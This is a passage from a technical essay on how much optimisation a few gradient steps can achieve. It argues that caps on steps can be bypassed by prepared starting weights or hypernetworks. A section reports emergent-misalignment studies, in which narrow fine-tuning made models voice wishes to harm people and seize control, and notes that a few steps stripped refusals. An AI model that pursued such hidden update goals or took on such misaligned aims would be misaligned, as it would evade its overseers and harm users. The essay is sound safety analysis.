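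They also tested whether depth matters in practice by training networks with one to five hidden layers, each with about 40,000 weights, to infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points with a single gradient step. The deeper networks did better. Networks that received the polynomial's coefficients directly gained nothing from more than one hidden layer, so the extra depth helped with learning from the points, not with representing the curve.

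The label must be recoverable from the gradient of the loss function. With half the squared error and an output of 0, the gradient is −3 for a label of 3 and −5 for a label of 5. With the absolute error, it is −1 for both. Finn and Levine prove that squared error and cross-entropy (which includes the next-token loss) meet this condition and that absolute error doesn't. They prove the theorem for plain gradient descent. Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry, which would make a numerical label hard to recover. A token is easier to recover, because when all scores start equal, only the correct token's score has a negative gradient.

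The network also needs one extra trainable input, a bias that starts at zero. Each $k_i$ compares two inputs by multiplying their features, so swapping the inputs gives the same number. Without the bias, the network couldn't distinguish the case where the example is from range 1 and the query is from range 2 from the reverse. The gradient step changes the bias, so the network can put the example's features in one half of a vector and the query's in the other.

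The theorem extends to any number of examples, provided the output doesn't depend on their order. One step averages the gradients over all the examples, and after it $z^\star$ contains a count of how often each kind of example occurred. (With numerical labels and squared error, no two examples may have the same input.)

### What the theorem rules out

The single step can imitate a long training run. Let $F$ be the output at $x^\star$ of a fresh, smooth network trained on all the examples together for a million steps. $F$ is continuous and doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so some starting network approximates it after one step. An upper bound on optimization power that depends only on the number of steps would therefore have to be at least as high for one step as for a million.

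The test-time loss doesn't show what such a step achieves, either. Finn and Levine note that their construction can produce any chosen behavior after the update, even if the gradient points in the wrong direction for the task. A system could therefore train on an innocuous prediction loss at test time and get better at something unrelated.

However, the theorem establishes only that suitable starting weights exist, and training may not find them. It also assumes exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighboring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a step of 0.0001 leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. Weights near zero can change by much smaller amounts, but in any finite format they can take only a limited number of values. The theorem rules out only a bound that holds for every starting model, so there may well be a useful bound on what one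 step can do with a given network, precision and learning rate.

Ordinary pretrained models probably aren't close to Finn and Levine's construction. Developers train them to make good predictions before any update, whereas the constructed network outputs only zeros until the gradient step. One gradient on one example may not find the change a task requires, even though Gan and Isola found that useful changes can be common near ordinary pretrained weights.

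### The lock and the key

In Finn and Levine's construction, the training example only selects an entry from a table completed before the example arrived. If there are 1,024 possible examples, one step can produce at most 1,024 adapted models, and the starting weights determine what each of them does. The optimization happened during outer training, and the step adds at most 10 bits of selection, much like choosing the prepared password adapter in the last section.

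John Wentworth reached a similar result for agents that observe the world, in *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* His measure of optimization, unlike Yudkowsky's, counts how many bits someone could learn about an agent's goal by looking only at the outcome. An agent that can bring about either of two outcomes, depending on its goal, exerts 1 bit of optimization.

Wentworth's toy example has an action $A$, an observation $O$ and an outcome $Y$, each either 0 or 1. $O$ is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ is 0 if $A$ matches $O$ and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that can't see $O$ has no control over $Y$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. If the agent can see $O$, it can copy it to get 0 or do the opposite to get 1. One bit of observation therefore adds exactly 1 bit of optimization, and Wentworth conjectured that $N$ bits of observation could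 never add more than $N$ bits of optimization.

He then found a counterexample. A channel passes on a message of a million bits if the sender includes the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. A sender who guesses the password succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$ and so gets about a billionth of a bit through per message on average, while a sender who has seen it gets about a million bits through. If the password is only 1 bit long, guessing works half the time and gets about 500,000 bits through on average, so seeing the password adds another 500,000. This gain grows without limit as the message gets longer. The relative gain is more modest, since seeing the 1-bit password only roughly doubles the number of bits the sender could get through by guessing.

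A follow-up post, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023), examines where the extra bits come from, using a simple model of a world made of bits. The result holds in that model, but only because somebody has already set up the world with a lock that the key fits. Writing out the rules of such a world in full takes more bits than the key unlocks, although regular rules can have a much shorter description. A commenter on the post made a similar point about a switch that sends the world down one of two paths. The switch makes a 1-bit choice, and most of the optimization went into narrowing the future down to those two paths.

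The optimization happens during outer training, which prepares the starting point so that one gradient step on the test-time example triggers the trained change. That step can still change the model's behavior dramatically, as with the password adapter.

Image classifiers trained with MAML also seem to learn most of what they need during outer training. By freezing layers and comparing internal representations, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) found strong evidence that the inner steps mostly reuse features the network already has, rather than substantially changing what it computes. A simplified method called ANIL adapts only the output layer at test time and, according to *Meta-ticket* (2022), performs about as well as full MAML. But *Meta-ticket* also reports that BOIL, a variant that freezes the output layer and adapts the rest, does better when the new tasks come from a different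 dataset. How much the inner steps need to change the network may therefore depend on how different the task is from those in outer training.

A trained starting point can also remain useful for many more gradient steps than it was trained for. Finn and Levine trained a model to recognize handwritten characters after 5 steps, then ran 100. Its accuracy on new images didn't fall, whereas a network that started from random weights badly overfitted the 20 training examples.

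### Language models trained to be updated

Several recent systems use the same idea for language models. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* has the clearest comparison, in a toy experiment on a transformer with its attention layers removed. The model predicts each token from only the one before it, so it can use earlier text only by storing that information in its weights. It does this by taking a gradient step after every token.

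If $W_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps and $\ell_t$ for the loss on token $t$, the two versions of outer training minimize

$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0) \qquad\qquad \text{meta-trained: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Ordinary training optimizes the starting weights to predict well without updates. Meta-training applies the updates during training and scores each prediction with the weights the model will have at that point. At test time, both models use the same type of update on the same kind of text. The updates improved predictions only slightly from ordinary starting weights, but with meta-trained weights the model did almost as well as a transformer with full attention. The starting weights accounted for nearly all of the difference, and a cap on gradient steps would have applied equally to both models.

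The gains are smaller in a realistic architecture, which already has attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens. In models with 760 million weights, meta-trained updates lowered the loss from 2.827 to 2.805 nats per token, equivalent to making the correct token about 2 percent more probable. With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, the system had a lower loss than full attention. These results are about text prediction, so they show that outer training can make small updates much more effective at storing information, but not that the updates optimize for any broader goal.

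Saka's experiments, by contrast, apply gradient steps to models that were not trained for such steps. Saka describes these experiments as the baseline that meta-trained systems improve on, and notes reports that those systems retrieve information from long texts better after tens of billions of tokens of additional training.

Outer training can also determine the update rule. In *GradLev* (2026), it optimizes both the starting weights and coefficients of the rule that turns each gradient into a weight change. A one-step cap is then even weaker evidence of limited optimization power, because the developer hasn't chosen the step's size and direction by hand.

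In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), the model takes a fixed number of gradient steps at test time on a set of reasoning attempts, with a loss that only rewards it for predicting their text. Outer training, however, scores the adapted model on the final task, so it selects starting weights for which learning to predict the attempts leads to better answers. The test-time loss alone therefore does not fully describe what the adaptation optimizes.

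*GradMem* (2026) keeps all weights frozen at test time and uses gradient steps to write a text into a small memory of 8 to 32 vectors. Its outer training backpropagates through each step, and adding steps can make that training less stable. Outer training may therefore be easiest to use effectively when there are few steps.

### Adapters without gradient steps

Outer training can even make the test-time gradient unnecessary. A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) trained one to read a query and produce a LoRA adapter for it in a single forward pass. They used about 1.3 million questions with answers from mathematics, coding, science and medicine. For each question, the hypernetwork produced an adapter, the frozen language model used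 it to predict the answer, and the gradient of the loss updated the hypernetwork. At test time the system needs no correct answer, loss or gradient, so it would comply with a cap of zero gradient steps.

One version of the system is close to a pure selector, because the hypernetwork only decides how much of each adapter to mix in from a bank of pretrained adapters. In another version, the hypernetwork generates the LoRA matrices directly. Both versions can also produce a range of adapters for the same query, so the system can sample several and take a vote among their answers.

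Using the average adapter from that range raised accuracy by 4.6 to 11.7 percent over hypernetworks that predict a single adapter. This comparison was among hypernetworks, so it doesn't show how the method would perform against gradient steps. Khan and colleagues also found that adapters generated for some queries worked on others, which suggests that much of each update was general preparation rather than a response to the particular query.

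*Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) did compare a hypernetwork with gradient-based adaptation. Its system, CLAW, adapts a world model, which is a network that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. In simulated walking and object-handling tasks, the agent first takes random actions in an unfamiliar environment. The hypernetwork then uses a few seconds of this data to generate LoRA adapters for every layer of the world model. CLAW did better than adapting the weights by gradient descent and avoided overfitting when data was scarce.

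The hypernetwork also did better when it was trained together with the world model than when it was added to a finished one. Joint training prepares the world model for the adapters, just as MAML prepares weights for a gradient step. However, the test environments came from the same families as the training environments, differing in things like the strength of a robot's motors. So the experiments don't show how well the hypernetwork would do in an environment unlike any it had trained on, where gradient descent could at least keep learning from new data.

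## What a few gradient steps have done in experiments

Most language models are not trained for test-time updates, so the results from prepared starting points may not carry over to them. In experiments on these ordinary models, a handful of gradient steps has produced anything from a small loss of accuracy to a gain of more than 20 percentage points.

Scores before and after an update do not alone show what the gradient steps achieved. A model may improve because it learned to put its answer where the grading program looks for it, or because it trained on examples that would have helped just as much in its prompt. An experiment needs a control to separate these effects, such as the same number of steps on a different loss. Much of the reported improvement also appears in the controls.

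### Retrieved passages and grid puzzles

In 2023, Hardt and Sun adapted a language model to each test passage by finding similar passages in the Pile, a large collection of text, and taking one gradient step on each. Training on as few as 20 of these passages greatly improved text prediction on more than 20 kinds of text. It also closed much of the gap between a small GPT-2 model and a model more than ten times its size. But the retrieved passages gave the model outside information about the test text, so the gain came partly from the search.

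*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a few worked examples of a hidden rule, which the model has to apply to a new grid. For each puzzle, the system built a small training set from the worked examples, partly by rotating and reflecting the grids, and trained a separate LoRA adapter on it. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53.0 percent of the public validation puzzles, a strong result at the time. In some settings, test-time training made a model up to six times as accurate. However, the model had already been fine-tuned on similar puzzles, which the paper lists as one of three conditions for success, so its starting point was partly prepared, although not by the meta-learning methods described earlier.

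### Practice problems written for the query

Song and colleagues tested QueST, which writes five practice problems for each query, on six models with 3 to 8 billion weights and seven sets of mathematics problems. They mostly used 10 gradient steps per query. Average accuracy rose by 5.8 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

They also tried two other updates on the same models: Tent, which raises the model's confidence, and TLM, which lowers its perplexity on the query text. These changed average accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.1 points. The choice of loss therefore mattered a great deal, since gradient steps on a less relevant loss had almost no effect.

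The gradient steps may have contributed little to the gain in a further test on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 53.4 percent before adaptation, 66.6 percent with practice problems but no LoRA training, and 68.6 percent with the full method. If the practice problems were in the prompt when there was no LoRA training, as seems likely, the gradient steps contributed only 2.0 of the 15.2 points gained. With practice problems unrelated to the query, the model scored 58.0 percent without LoRA training and 58.8 percent with it.

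Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B averaged 24.7 percent, well below its base model's 42.0 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 22.2 percent before adaptation and 47.0 percent after. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. A model that does worse than guessing may be failing to give its answers in the expected format, and fixing that can add many points without improving its reasoning.

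The failures also suggest that the model partly learns the form of a good solution. In one geometry problem, the adapted model computed an impossible cosine, identified the value as impossible, then started a new numbered step and repeated the same faulty calculation. Song and colleagues point out that the practice solutions never show anyone finding and fixing a mistake.

Even so, QueST scored higher than a vote among up to 64 answers from the frozen model on all three benchmarks used for this comparison, while generating fewer tokens. The token count leaves out the compute used for the gradient steps, but the result suggests that the method does more than repeated sampling and voting.

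### Ten steps on a single problem

The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain it is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is 0.69 nats if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.33 nats if one has a probability of 90 percent and the other 10 percent. Tent minimizes entropy on images, and *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) minimized it on a language model's answers to a single mathematics problem.

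In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. The loss was the average entropy over the tokens of the model's own answers, so it did not depend on whether those answers were right. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests, a logic test and a programming test rose from 29.2 to 51.1 percent. Another model, trained with more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning on 129,000 problems, also averaged 51.1 percent.

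Minimizing entropy shifts probability toward the answers the model already favors. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40 percent of its attempts and gives each of four wrong answers in 15 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy on that question rises from 40 to 100 percent. On Yudkowsky's scale this is only 1.3 bits, because the right answer was already fairly likely. When a model's most common answer is wrong, the same training lowers its accuracy on the question to zero.

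The results on other models fit this explanation. The same treatment raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 37.3 to 42.9 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 32.0 to 33.1. Two models that had already received further training scored lower afterward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 50.3 to 49.8, and SimpleRL-Zoo, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, fell from 49.3 to 44.5.

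Gao and colleagues did need an answer key to choose the problem, because they picked one that the model got right in some attempts and wrong in others. One run's average mathematics score could also be twice another's when only the random seed differed.

The reported scores also appear to be peaks rather than averages. Gao and colleagues chose their training temperature, which controls how random the sampled answers are, partly because it made results more variable, which gave a chance of higher peaks. Keeping the best of 16 runs can add as many as 4 bits of selection, even though each run takes only 10 steps.

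Accuracy peaked at about step 10 and then declined, even though entropy kept falling. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence and think the method reshapes the model's existing knowledge without adding to it. A cap of 10 steps would have stopped this adaptation near its peak accuracy.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and 24.1 with rewards for a particular kind of incorrect answer.

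These runs took well over a hundred steps, so they do not show what a tight cap would allow, but they are a useful control for other experiments on this model. The 10 steps of entropy minimization raised its MATH500 score by 25.8 points, only slightly more than random rewards did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different setups, but the model clearly did not need a useful training signal to make a large gain on this benchmark.

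Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to this model's habit of reasoning in code without running it, which helps it with mathematics. The share of answers that used code rose from 65 to more than 90 percent, an increase in probability of about 1.4 times, or roughly half a bit. They argue that a clipping rule in the training algorithm favored tokens that were already likely. When they switched the rule off, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains. Rewards that worked on Qwen models often failed on Llama and OLMo models.

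In this case, training changed the behavior without optimizing for the stated goal. Someone who measured only the outcomes would see that right answers had become more common and might conclude that the training had optimized for them.

### A gradient that only ranks matrices

*Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as adapting a language model with a single gradient step on 100 examples. However, the method uses the gradient only to help decide which weight matrices to compress, not to update the weights.

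Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts, each with a size called a singular value. An earlier method, LASER, removes the smallest parts from one matrix at a time, tests the model on the target task after each change, and keeps the best version. This takes a long time because a model has many matrices. Sreeram and colleagues shorten the search by calculating how the loss would respond to each singular value $\sigma_i$:

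$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i$$

Here $G$ is the gradient for the whole matrix, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the directions of part $i$. For each matrix, the program adds up the negative values for the last twenty singular values, then tries compressing the matrices with the most negative totals.

This rule is puzzling because a negative derivative means that a larger singular value would lower the loss, which is a reason to keep the part rather than remove it. The ranking may still find useful matrices, but the paper's explanation does not fit the formula as printed.

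The advertised gain of 24.6 points comes from one dataset and one model, GPT-J. LASER scored 38.3 percent, and the best version of the new method scored 62.9. The gain over the unmodified model, which scored 37.1, was 25.8 points. But a LASER search without the gradient reached 62.6 percent when it compared candidates on 100 random examples instead of the first fifth of the dataset. The gradient therefore made the search faster but hardly more accurate on this task. Across eight datasets, the 100-example LASER search without the gradient improved accuracy by an average of 10.4 points, compared with 7.7 when the gradient narrowed the choice of candidates.

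The 62.9 percent may not reflect better reasoning either. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, so there are only two possible answers, and the scores of 37.1 and 62.9 add up to exactly 100. A model would get these two scores if it first gave one answer to every question and then gave the other answer to every question.

The final version of the paper's method also splits each chosen matrix into blocks of rows and compresses each block separately. Its gains on the other datasets ranged from zero to 17.5 points. TruthfulQA stayed at 54.9 percent and HotPotQA went from 19.6 to 19.7, while CounterFact rose from 13.1 to 24.2. The average gain for RoBERTa, a smaller model, was 2.9 points.

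A step cap would not restrict this method, which takes no gradient steps on the weights. The method can still change a matrix drastically. In a full search, the best settings for GPT-J kept only about 4 percent of the compressed matrix on average. The original LASER search covers 28 layers, two matrices per layer and nine compression rates, which makes 505 candidates including the unmodified model. Choosing the best of them therefore takes at most 9 bits relative to a random choice.

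### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind.

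Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment in a smaller model with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. They described a sharp transition during training, when the adapter's direction and the model's behavior changed together.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a learning rate of 0.00002. The adapter had only rank one, but its scale $s$ was 256. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $A$ of length 1, the first Adam step on such an adapter is four times as long as one that updates every entry of the matrix directly at the same learning rate.

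They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, with about 700 steps in each phase. The first phase produced broad misalignment. It seemed to disappear after only 5 steps (40 examples) of safe advice, and it did not return when the model trained on risky advice again.

That quick recovery was mostly an artifact of answer length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and retraining on risky advice could make the model misaligned again. The adapter's direction jumped near step 200 of the first phase, but the jump did not match any change in the misalignment scores. Their results therefore confirm the effect, but not that a sudden turn in the adapter's direction marks its start.

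Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide better evidence about timing in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained 12 open models on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA adapters, for about 40 steps of 128 examples each. Every few steps, they had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. When trained on secure code, one model completed that sentence with the speaker ending a friendship, but when trained on insecure code, it had the speaker threaten someone at gunpoint.

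Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a shift only if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 models shifted in both training runs. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, the last test without a significant shift was at step 8 in both runs. For Qwen3-235B, it was at step 12 in one run and step 24 in the other. Three more models shifted in only one of two runs, and their last tests without a significant shift were at steps 28 to 36.

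A cap of 8 steps would thus have prevented a detectable broad shift in all these cases, though the tests may have missed a small one. The cap would not have stopped the harmful training from succeeding, because by step 8 DeepSeek-V3.1 had already learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in the other.

The timing depends on what the test measures. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became less truthful after step 3, when it had learned only 6 percent of the coding skill. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models shifted, and stopping early never both avoided the shift and kept at least 90 percent of the intended skill. Medical advice is closer to the harms in their test, so the narrow and broad effects were harder to separate.

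Safety researchers reported in May 2026 that one or two gradient steps removed most refusals in several smaller open models, and that the largest model they tested needed about five in one setting.

### The results side by side

The table compares these recent experiments and the earlier one-step adaptation of CLIP. It leaves out systems that use hundreds of scored attempts for each step, such as the one by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

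| Experiment | Model | Steps and learning rate | What changed | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, practice problems | Qwen3-4B-Base | 10 or 40 steps, 0.0001 | LoRA, rank 16 | 34.5% to 41.7% on seven mathematics sets | Tent 36.6%, TLM 36.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, entropy on one problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10 steps, 0.00002 | Model weights, no adapter described | 29.2% to 51.1% on six tests | Reinforcement learning on one problem for 1,000 steps: 47.7% |
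| Same method | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | Same | 32.0% to 33.1% | Starting model only |
| Same method | SimpleRL-Zoo | Same | Same | 49.3% to 44.5% | Starting model only |
| Sukumar and Thayasiyam, confidence on one image | CLIP | 1 step, 0.005 | 2,048 numbers in the prompt | −0.03 points on ImageNet-A | Same procedure without the step |
| Shao and colleagues, random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Well over 100 steps | Model weights | +21.4 points on MATH500 | Rewards for correct answers: +29.1 |
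| Sreeram and colleagues, matrix compression | GPT-J | No steps, one gradient | One compressed matrix | 37.1% to 62.9% on one dataset | Search without the gradient: 62.6% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code | DeepSeek-V3.1 | About 40 steps, rate set per model | LoRA, rank 32 | 3.1 and 4.4 points less aligned on a 10-point scale, in two runs | Same training on secure code |
| Rao and colleagues, return to safe advice | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 5 steps, 0.00002 | One rank-one adapter | Misalignment seems to vanish | Answers of similar length: rapid recovery largely disappears |

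In these experiments, the number of steps predicts very little about the effect of adaptation. Ten steps with the same settings raised one model's average by 21.9 points and lowered another's by 4.8 points.

### What predicts the size of the shift

Model size is one possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Among the 12 open models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to become more misaligned after training, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Models with more than 200 billion weights account for most of the insecure-code correlation, and the researchers chose a separate learning rate for each model, so size was not the only difference. In the experiment on refusals, however, the largest model needed the most steps. QueST's gains show no clear trend with size, although its models ranged only from 3 to 8 billion weights.

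The learning rate matters. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives no access to intermediate versions of a model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early. They instead cut the learning rate to 3 percent of its default, which removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the coding skill. In the entropy experiments, a learning rate of 0.00002 gave the best results after 10 steps. Lower rates were slower, and higher ones may have made the model overconfident too quickly.

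However, changing the learning rate during training may not separate wanted from unwanted effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, the models became more misaligned as the training loss fell. How much a model has learned from the harmful examples may therefore predict misalignment better than the learning rate alone. The GPT-4o result looks different, perhaps because insecure code is less closely related to the broad misalignment than harmful advice is.

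The third candidate is how close the model already was to the behavior. Entropy minimization and random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more than Llama models, apparently because Qwen already had behaviors that led to right answers. This also fits the earlier findings that random weight changes or training only 13 parameters can bring out abilities a model already has.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea for misalignment. Before the harmful training, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) while it read each test question, and used them to predict how harmful its answers would be after training. The predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. The pretrained model, from before any safety training, also tended to do worse on the same questions as the misaligned model, with an average correlation of about 0.3.

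Schreiber and Goldstein found a result that seems to contradict this. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code. But these models had more alignment to lose, and they may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A model that behaves well may also be only a small change away from behaving badly, and its usual answers would not reveal that.

The outcome depends on the training data as well as the starting model. Zhang and colleagues trained on answers people had posted to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some.

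## Adaptation by reward, where each step rests on many samples

Most of the gradient steps described so far used a few examples or a short stretch of text. When a model learns from scored attempts at a task, a single step can use hundreds of attempts but still counts as only one step toward a cap.

TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in January 2026, is a clear example. It trains a language model on a single hard problem, such as writing the fastest possible program for one computation. It returns the best solution found at any point in the run, so the average attempt can be poor and nobody needs the trained model afterward.

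### One step of TTT-Discover

Suppose the problem is to write a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The reward is proportional to the inverse of the kernel's running time, or zero if its output is wrong. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The system picks eight earlier solutions from an archive.
2. The model writes 64 rollouts for each of them. A rollout consists of some reasoning and a new kernel, with the earlier solution in the prompt as a starting point.
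3. A program checks and times all 512 kernels.
4. The system stores at most the two best new kernels from each starting solution. The archive keeps the 1,000 fastest, along with the solutions it began with.
5. The system computes one gradient from the whole batch and takes one Adam step on the model's LoRA matrices.

The rule for picking starting solutions is a variant of PUCT, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use to decide which moves to explore. Each stored solution $s$ gets a score, and the system prefers high scores:

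$$\text{score}(s) = Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any rollout starting from $s$ has reached, or the reward of $s$ itself if the system has never started from it. A fast kernel whose revisions all turned out slower therefore loses priority. The second term favors solutions that the system has rarely started from. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, $T$ counts all the starts so far, and $n(s)$ counts the starts from $s$ and its descendants. $R_{\max} - R_{\min}$ is the range of rewards in the archive, and the constant $c$ is 1. After picking a solution, the system excludes its ancestors and descendants from the same batch, so the eight starting points come from different lines of development.

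Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 50 such steps per problem on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with LoRA matrices of rank 32. Each problem took 25,600 rollouts and cost about $500. At an average of 16,000 generated tokens per rollout, the 50 gradient steps required about 410 million tokens.

The run can change each LoRA weight only slightly. With its learning rate of 0.00004 and its Adam settings, no weight can move by more than about 0.0023 in 50 steps. For comparison, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 could move a weight by 0.001 in the earlier example.

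The number of rollouts matters because an update can only reinforce solutions that the model has sampled. If a model writes a good solution once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 4 rollouts includes it 0.4 percent of the time and a batch of 512 includes it 40 percent of the time. More rollouts also make the gradient less noisy. In Gan and Isola's side experiment, one step computed from a very large number of answers did about as well as 200 ordinary steps.

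### How rewards become an update

Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues object that this hardly distinguishes a kernel that takes 1,900 microseconds from one that takes 2,000, even if the faster one required a breakthrough, because the rewards differ by only 5 percent. They maximize an "entropic objective" instead:

$$J_\beta = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

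The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the model's rollouts, and $R$ is the reward. In the resulting update, each rollout gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. The weights are almost equal when $\beta$ is near zero, and the best rollout gets nearly all the weight when $\beta$ is very large.

A fixed $\beta$ that worked across problems was hard to find. A large value made training unstable early on, while a small one gave almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. The system therefore sets $\beta$ separately for each group of 64 rollouts. It treats their shares of the total weight, $q_1$ to $q_{64}$, as a probability distribution and raises $\beta$ until

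$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} q_i \ln(64\,q_i) = \ln 2$$

The left side is the KL divergence of the weighted rollouts from equal weighting. Its target is $\ln 2$ nats, or 1 bit, which is also the divergence from keeping only the better half of the rollouts. If one rollout beats 63 equally good others, it gets about 31 percent of the weight, or twenty times an equal share.

The target for each step is thus a distribution 1 bit away from the current model's, and the steps compound because each one samples from the model that the last one improved. If the model hit the target every time by keeping the better half of its outputs, only the best $2^{-50}$ of its original distribution would be left after 50 steps, which is 50 bits of selection. Best-of-25,600 sampling from the frozen model gives about 13 bits with the same number of rollouts. The 50 bits are only an illustration, since a real Adam step may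 fall short of the target or overshoot it. The constraint applies to each step separately, so it doesn't limit how far the model ends up from its starting point.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the weights. If the rewards lie between 0.99 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, with the same relative spacing, $\beta$ becomes a hundred times larger. The weights therefore favor better solutions just as strongly when all the solutions are close to the best possible score.

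### Records, near misses and ties

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human result and with the best of 25,600 answers from the frozen model.

| Problem | Better is | Best human | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, bound | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, bound | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
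| Second autocorrelation inequality, bound | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode kernel, microseconds | Lower | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest, points | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest, points | Higher | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

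The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference between members of the two sets occurs as rarely as possible. AlphaEvolve, an earlier search system from Google, had lowered the best human bound to 0.380924. TTT-Discover's further improvement was 16 times as large, but its bound is only about 0.01 percent below the human one. Sampling from the frozen model also beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve.

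Sampling did far worse on the TriMul kernel, where its best result was nearly four times slower than the best human entry. None of its 25,600 attempts ran faster than 5,390 microseconds, which implies with 95 percent confidence that the starting model, working from scratch, would write a kernel as fast as TTT-Discover's less than once in about 8,500 attempts. TTT-Discover's result therefore represents at least 13 bits of optimization relative to a single attempt. Its kernel also ran in less than half the best human time on an A100, an older chip whose timings were never part of the reward.

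TTT-Discover gained little or nothing on other problems. Its MLA-Decode kernel was not significantly faster than the best human entry on any of three test machines. On the second autocorrelation inequality, it beat the human bound but not the 0.9610 of a later version of AlphaEvolve. On circle packing, using a smaller model instead of gpt-oss-120b, it only matched the known records. It won the geometry contest by 65 points out of more than half a million, and that run started from another AI system's program, which would already have placed fifth.

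### What the weight updates add

TTT-Discover combines weight updates with search from stored solutions, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on the TriMul kernel. Every run in the next table used 25,600 rollouts. The times come from the researchers' own evaluator instead of the official leaderboard, so they differ slightly from those in the table above.

| Weight updates | Where rollouts start | Best kernel, microseconds |
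|---|---|---|
| None | From scratch | 5,352 |
| 50 steps, average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| 50 steps, entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | From scratch | 5,274 |
| None | Stored solutions, PUCT | 2,061 |
| 50 steps, average reward | Stored solutions, PUCT | 1,986 |
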